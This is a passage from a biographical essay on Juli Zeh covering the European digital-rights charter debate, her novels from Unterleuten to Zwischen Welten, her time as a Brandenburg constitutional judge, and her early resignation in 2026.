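Digital-rights campaigners were divided. A former legislator and founder of a Swedish digital-rights group argued in *New Charter unlikely to solve ailments of fundamental rights in digital environments* that Europe already had enough strong texts, that governments were ignoring them, and that lobbyists might use negotiations over a new one to undo recent progress. Von Weizsäcker and Schräpel (2016) replied to such doubts in *Why we should support the "European Charter of digital fundamental rights"* by pointing to big data, artificial intelligence, and the tension between national laws and a global internet. They told the lawyers to stop complaining about bad drafting and help repair the text.

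The sceptics were largely right about data protection. The EU had adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in April 2016, seven months before the charter appeared, and the regulation already restricted purely automated decisions with serious consequences. The supporters have the better case on artificial intelligence, since the EU later decided that it needed new rules. Its AI Act of 2024 bans, for example, systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile of that person.

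The initiators published a revised charter in April 2018, with 18 articles instead of 23. According to Towfigh, critics still objected the following year that the discussion remained too German for a European project, that existing law left room for new interpretations, and that the charter omitted freedom of assembly and association. The EU has never adopted the charter.

### *Unterleuten* and *Leere Herzen*

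Zeh's literary reputation grew during the campaign. She won the Thomas Mann Prize in 2013, according to the biographical note in a volume of her essays. In *Treideln* she had advised authors with a political message to write essays, and *Unterleuten* (2016), the novel that brought her a much wider readership in Germany, has no single message like that of *Corpus Delicti*.

*Unterleuten* is set in an invented village in Brandenburg, where a company plans to build a wind farm. Whoever owns the right piece of land could make a lot of money. The plan revives a feud between two old men that goes back to the East German collective farm, and draws in newcomers from the city who had hoped for peace and unspoilt nature. Zeh moves from one villager's point of view to the next. Each has understandable reasons and misjudges the others, so the reader's sympathies keep shifting.

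The villagers prefer to settle their quarrels through favours, debts and threats, without the police or the courts. Zeh had already depicted a small society with its own rules in *Spieltrieb*, but there two pupils set them. In *Unterleuten* the rules have developed over decades, and nobody can explain them to an outsider. The village also has a form of surveillance that requires no technology, as everyone watches everyone else and often draws false conclusions.

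One of the newcomers, the horse trainer Linda Franzen, lives by the maxims of Manfred Gortz, a success coach Zeh invented. Zeh also wrote his book, *Dein Erfolg* ("Your success"), which readers could buy, so an allegation that she had plagiarised Gortz came to nothing.

*Leere Herzen* (2017; *Empty Hearts* in English) is closer to the campaign. Zeh set it in Germany in 2025, where a populist movement has taken power and is dismantling democratic institutions through "efficiency packages". Britta Söldner and her business partner Babak run what looks like a therapy practice in Braunschweig. Babak's software, Lassie, searches online data for people who are likely to kill themselves. The firm contacts them and puts them through increasingly harsh tests. Most decide that they want to live, and Britta counts them as cured. She sells the few who still want to die to terrorist groups as suicide attackers.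 The business runs smoothly until there is an attack she did not arrange.

In *Corpus Delicti* the state was easy to condemn because it relied on a DNA match that led to the wrong man. Lassie, by contrast, usually finds the right people. Britta can even claim that her surveillance saves lives, as most of her clients would never have found help on their own, and this makes her more disturbing than the propagandist Kramer. Her firm does wrong by using accurate forecasts to profit from people's despair, which it learns about before anyone close to them does.

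Alt (2021), in *Verkörperungen der (Ohn-)Macht bei Juli Zeh*, reads *Leere Herzen* together with *Spieltrieb* and *Corpus Delicti* as a critique of how political power is exercised today, with control and discipline aimed at the human body. In *Leere Herzen* a small private company exercises that control without any government order, using traces that its clients have left online. Britta has stopped voting and prefers not to think about politics. Like the residents in Zeh's 2013 comparison, who watch while others clear out the house, she looks on, but she has also found a way to make money from what is happening.

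## Constitutional judge and best-selling author (2018 to 2026)

On 12 December 2018 the Landtag, Brandenburg's parliament, elected Zeh to the state's constitutional court in Potsdam. About a year earlier she had published *Leere Herzen*, a novel whose heroine has stopped voting. She served as an honorary judge for almost eight years while continuing to write. In late October 2026 newspapers reported that she was leaving the court early.

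### A seat on the state's highest court

Each German state has its own constitution. Brandenburg's dates from 1992 and, unlike the Basic Law, has an article that expressly gives people the right to decide who may obtain and use their personal data. The state founded its constitutional court in 1993, and the Brandenburg Landtag describes it as the third constitutional organ, beside parliament and government. The judges decide whether state laws and regulations comply with the constitution, and they settle disputes over the rights of the Landtag, the government and the parties. Citizens and municipalities can also bring complaints against the state. The court has no power over federal laws, such as the passport rules that Zeh challenged in 2008.

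The court has nine judges, each elected by the Landtag for ten years. As Landtag Brandenburg's *Landtag wählt zwei neue Richter am Verfassungsgericht Brandenburg* (2021) notes, a candidate needs the votes of two thirds of the members, or 59 out of 88. According to *Verfassungsgerichtsbarkeit im Land Brandenburg*, the parliamentary groups propose the candidates, and the proposals should adequately represent the political forces in the state. Judges cannot serve a second term and have to retire at 68. The ban on second terms protects their independence, because they have no reason to please the parties in the hope of re-election.

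The two-thirds rule forces the parties to agree on people their opponents can accept. It is newer than the court. According to Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Landesverfassungsgericht Brandenburg*, a data set by the political scientist Werner Reutter, 45 votes were enough in 1993 and 1996, but the threshold was 59 by November 1998. Such a rule works only while the parties willing to compromise together hold two thirds of the seats, as they did in 2018.

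Reutter's data omit the judges' names, but only one entry for that election fits Zeh, a woman born in 1974 with a doctorate. The Social Democrats (SPD), whom she had joined in 2017, proposed her, and 71 of the 80 members who voted supported her. The Landtag elected seven judges that day, on proposals from the SPD, the Christian Democrats (CDU), the Left and the Greens. The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) also made nominations, but nobody it nominated was elected.

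Zeh's term began on 22 January 2019 and would have ended on 21 January 2029. At the court she used her legal name, Julia Barbara Finck, so a search for "Zeh" in the published judgments will not find her.

A third of the judges come from the professional judiciary, another third have a legal qualification, and the rest need neither. Reutter's data class Zeh as a lay judge, although she had passed both state examinations. Another artist, the film director Andreas Dresen, was a judge on the court until the end of 2022.

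The office is honorary, but it comes with some pay and a good deal of work. Finanzministerium Brandenburg's *Verfassungsgericht des Landes Brandenburg* puts a judge's monthly compensation at 22 per cent of a Landtag member's pay. The 2026 budget sets aside 165,000 euros for all nine judges, or roughly 1,500 euros a month each. In *Benjamin Raschke spricht zum Gesetzentwurf zur Änderung des Verfassungsgerichtsgesetzes*, the Green politician argued that professional judges could not do this work on the side and should get time off from their ordinary courts. He conceded that this would favour one third of the bench. It would not have helped a novelist like Zeh, who has no employer to release her.

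### Two rulings against the parliamentary majority

On 31 January 2019, nine days after Zeh's term began, the Landtag passed Germany's first gender-parity law for a state election, which required parties to alternate women and men on their candidate lists. Supporters pointed out that women held far fewer than half the seats, and that the state constitution obliges Brandenburg to work towards equality. The AfD and the far-right NPD challenged the law in court.

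The judges struck down the parity law on 23 October 2020, in the court's best-known decision of these years. They held that it interfered with the parties' freedom to choose their candidates and with their equal chances in elections. In their view, members of parliament represent the whole people rather than the group they belong to, so parliament does not have to mirror the population. The judges did not rule out parity rules permanently, but said that such a deep change to the democratic system had to be made in the constitution itself, not by an ordinary law. Thuringia's constitutional court had struck down a similar law three months earlier.

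The second ruling concerned the "Brandenburg-Paket", up to two billion euros of borrowing for 2023 and 2024. The Landtag had declared an emergency and authorised the borrowing to cushion the effects of Russia's war against Ukraine. The constitution normally forbids new debt but allows an exception in emergencies. Twenty-three AfD members asked the court to review the law, which a fifth of the Landtag's members may demand without having suffered any harm themselves. A press photograph published with MOZ's *Justiz Brandenburg* shows Zeh on the bench on 21 June 2024 as the court's president, Markus Möller, announces the decision.

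The AfD won in part. The court accepted that a parliament may borrow in an emergency, but held that parliament must explain how the spending is connected to that emergency, which the Landtag had not done sufficiently. The Federal Constitutional Court had applied a similar standard to the federal government in November 2023.

A German court publishes its reasoning as that of the whole bench, so neither judgment shows what Zeh thought. But both are evidence against the suspicion that constitutional judges simply follow the parties that proposed them. The SPD led the state government in both cases and had proposed three of the seven judges elected in 2018. It lost both times, at least in part, to a party that had proposed none of them.

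### Novels about people who disagree

Zeh continued to publish novels at the same pace. In *Neujahr* (2018; *New Year* in English), a young father who suffers from panic attacks cycles up a mountain on Lanzarote and remembers that he and his little sister were once left alone there as children. The book has little to do with politics, but her next two novels for adults deal with a society in which people have stopped talking to each other.

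*Über Menschen* (2021; *About People*) became one of the year's biggest bestsellers in Germany. Dora, who works in advertising, leaves Berlin for a village in Brandenburg in the first spring of the pandemic. She is also leaving her boyfriend, a climate activist who now follows the infection figures with the same zeal and wants to control what she does. Her new neighbour, Gote, introduces himself over the garden wall as the village Nazi. He means it and has a record of violence, but he also brings her furniture and helps with the house without being asked, and she grows fond of him and his daughter.

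The German title can mean "About people", but written as one word it is Nietzsche's term for superhumans. Zeh aims the pun at anyone who feels superior, including Dora, who has to admit that she enjoys being on the right side. Without excusing Gote's opinions, Zeh explores how someone who finds them repellent should deal with having to live next door to him.

Zeh makes this question easier than it is in life. Gote turns out to be fatally ill, so Dora can look after him without having to decide how to live beside him for the next thirty years. She is also not one of the people he hates. His help with the furniture would hardly be a reason for a neighbour he hated for her skin colour to give him a chance.

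Zeh wrote *Zwischen Welten* ("Between worlds", 2023) with the novelist Simon Urban. Stefan, an editor at a Hamburg weekly, and Theresa, who runs a dairy farm in Brandenburg, shared a flat as students and meet again by chance after twenty years. The book consists entirely of their emails and chat messages, in which they quarrel about climate policy, gender-neutral language and the war in Ukraine. Stefan's newspaper becomes the target of online outrage, while Theresa, worn down by rules and debts, is drawn into increasingly radical protest. The form suits the subject, because two people who like each other when they meet become harsher in writing. But both have to voice positions that readers know from the newspapers, and they can sound more like columnists than old friends.

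In 2024 Zeh told the literary scholar Erik Schilling that her books do not send political messages. This fits the advice she gave authors in *Treideln*, and it is true of *Unterleuten* and mostly true of *Über Menschen*, in which nobody is simply right. It is hard to reconcile with *Corpus Delicti*, which leaves no doubt that its health dictatorship is wrong. The two could be reconciled if "message" means only an instruction to the reader on what to do or how to vote, since none of her novels contains one. But choosing whose reasons to present sympathetically is also a political decision, and Zeh has given a lot of space to people her urban readers tend to avoid.

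### Honours and the letter on Ukraine

Germany awarded Zeh its Order of Merit in 2018. In 2019 the city of Cologne gave her the Heinrich Böll Prize, named after a novelist who also often intervened in politics. She devoted her acceptance speech to political disaffection.

Zeh's most disputed intervention of these years was signing an open letter to Chancellor Olaf Scholz, which the feminist magazine *Emma* published on 29 April 2022. Russia had begun its full-scale invasion of Ukraine two months earlier, and the Bundestag had voted the day before to send Ukraine heavy weapons. The 28 first signatories, including Zeh and Dresen, her colleague at the court, asked Scholz not to supply the weapons and to work for a ceasefire and a compromise that both sides could accept.

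The signatories condemned the invasion and recognised a duty not to give in to violence, but they saw two limits to that duty. One was the risk of nuclear war, since large deliveries of heavy weapons might make Germany a party to the conflict, and a Russian strike on Germany could then draw in the whole of NATO. The other was the suffering of Ukrainian civilians, which at some point would be out of all proportion even to justified resistance. The signatories added that this was not for the Ukrainian government alone to judge.

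The second limit is weaker. In international law, proportionality restricts the force a defender may use against an attacker. It does not limit how much suffering a defender may accept before giving up, and the letter did not explain why outsiders should decide that. The nuclear argument deserved a serious answer, since nobody could calculate the risk. But as a general rule, it would let any nuclear power keep what it seizes if its threats are frightening enough.

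Other writers and politicians, including the novelist Daniel Kehlmann, replied in *Die Zeit* a few days later. They argued that anyone who wants a negotiated peace that is more than submission has to strengthen Ukraine's ability to defend itself, because Russia would otherwise have no reason to negotiate. Zeh held to her position and at the end of June signed a second appeal in *Die Zeit*, which urged Western governments to work for negotiations. Trojanow and Haslinger, with whom she had organised the writers' appeal of 2013, also signed it. Germany delivered heavy artillery that summer and agreed to send battle tanks in January 2023. Russia did not attack NATO in response, which counts against the letter's more alarming forecast but does not prove that there was no risk.

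A constitutional judge in an honorary post may take part in such debates. This one concerned foreign policy, a federal responsibility, so it was unlikely to come before a court in Potsdam. In 2026 Zeh was discussed as a possible candidate for Federal President, Germany's largely ceremonial head of state, but she declined.

### The early departure

On 28 October 2026 the Landtag confirmed that Zeh had asked to be released from her post at the court, with more than two years of her term remaining. She cited heavy professional commitments, according to Berliner Morgenpost's *„Berufliche Verpflichtungen“: Zeh gibt Amt als Verfassungsrichterin vorzeitig auf* (2026), which credits the *Märkische Allgemeine Zeitung* with the first report. FAZ's *Wieso Juli Zeh laut Bericht als Verfassungsrichterin aufhört* adds that she regretted the decision.

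The reason is plausible, since the film of *Corpus Delicti* was due in cinemas that month and her new novel, *Pony Show*, had just come out. The novel includes a portrayal of the courts and received mixed reviews. The honorary office had allowed her to combine law and writing for longer than she had thought possible as a young lawyer, when she turned down a post as a judge.

Ulrich Thiessen, a commentator at the regional newspaper *Märkische Oderzeitung* (MOZ), was less forgiving. His piece ran under the headline that the constitutional court is no playground, and its introduction warned of far-reaching consequences. The concern is understandable because after her election as a judge, the AfD won 30 of the Landtag's 88 seats in the state election of September 2024. BreakingNews.ie's *What can Germany's far-right AfD do with its blocking minorities?* explains that a party with more than a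 third of the seats can stop any decision that needs two thirds, including appointments to bodies essential to the rule of law. The other parties together won 58 seats, one fewer than they need to elect a judge.

Rundschau Online's *AfD mit Sperrminorität* reports that the AfD promptly demanded a say in the succession. As the second-largest party in the Landtag, it can appeal to the principle that the proposals should reflect the political forces in the state. But the principle doesn't guarantee that its candidate will be elected, and the other parties can block an AfD candidate just as easily as the AfD can block theirs. The BSW, which broke away from the Left, said it was open to proposals from any side, according to MOZ's *Verfassungsgericht Brandenburg*.

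In ntv's *Verfassungsgerichtspräsident* (2026), published a month before Zeh's departure became known, Möller discussed the conditions under which an AfD judge might be conceivable. No member of the party had sat on the court until then. A study by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a foundation close to the SPD, had also considered what an authoritarian populist party could do in Brandenburg with a blocking minority.

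Brandenburg has no easy way around the problem. In December 2024 the two federal chambers changed the Basic Law so that if one of them fails to elect a judge to the Federal Constitutional Court, the other can elect one instead. But Brandenburg has only one chamber. Amending its constitution also requires two thirds of the seats, so the AfD could block that as well.

Thiessen's criticism is fair in that Zeh's resignation brought this conflict forward, but she did not create it. According to Reutter's data, the terms of all seven judges elected in 2018 were due to end in January or June 2029. The present Landtag normally sits until the autumn of that year, so it would have faced the same parliamentary arithmetic with seven seats to fill instead of one. By early December 2026, no successor to Zeh had emerged.
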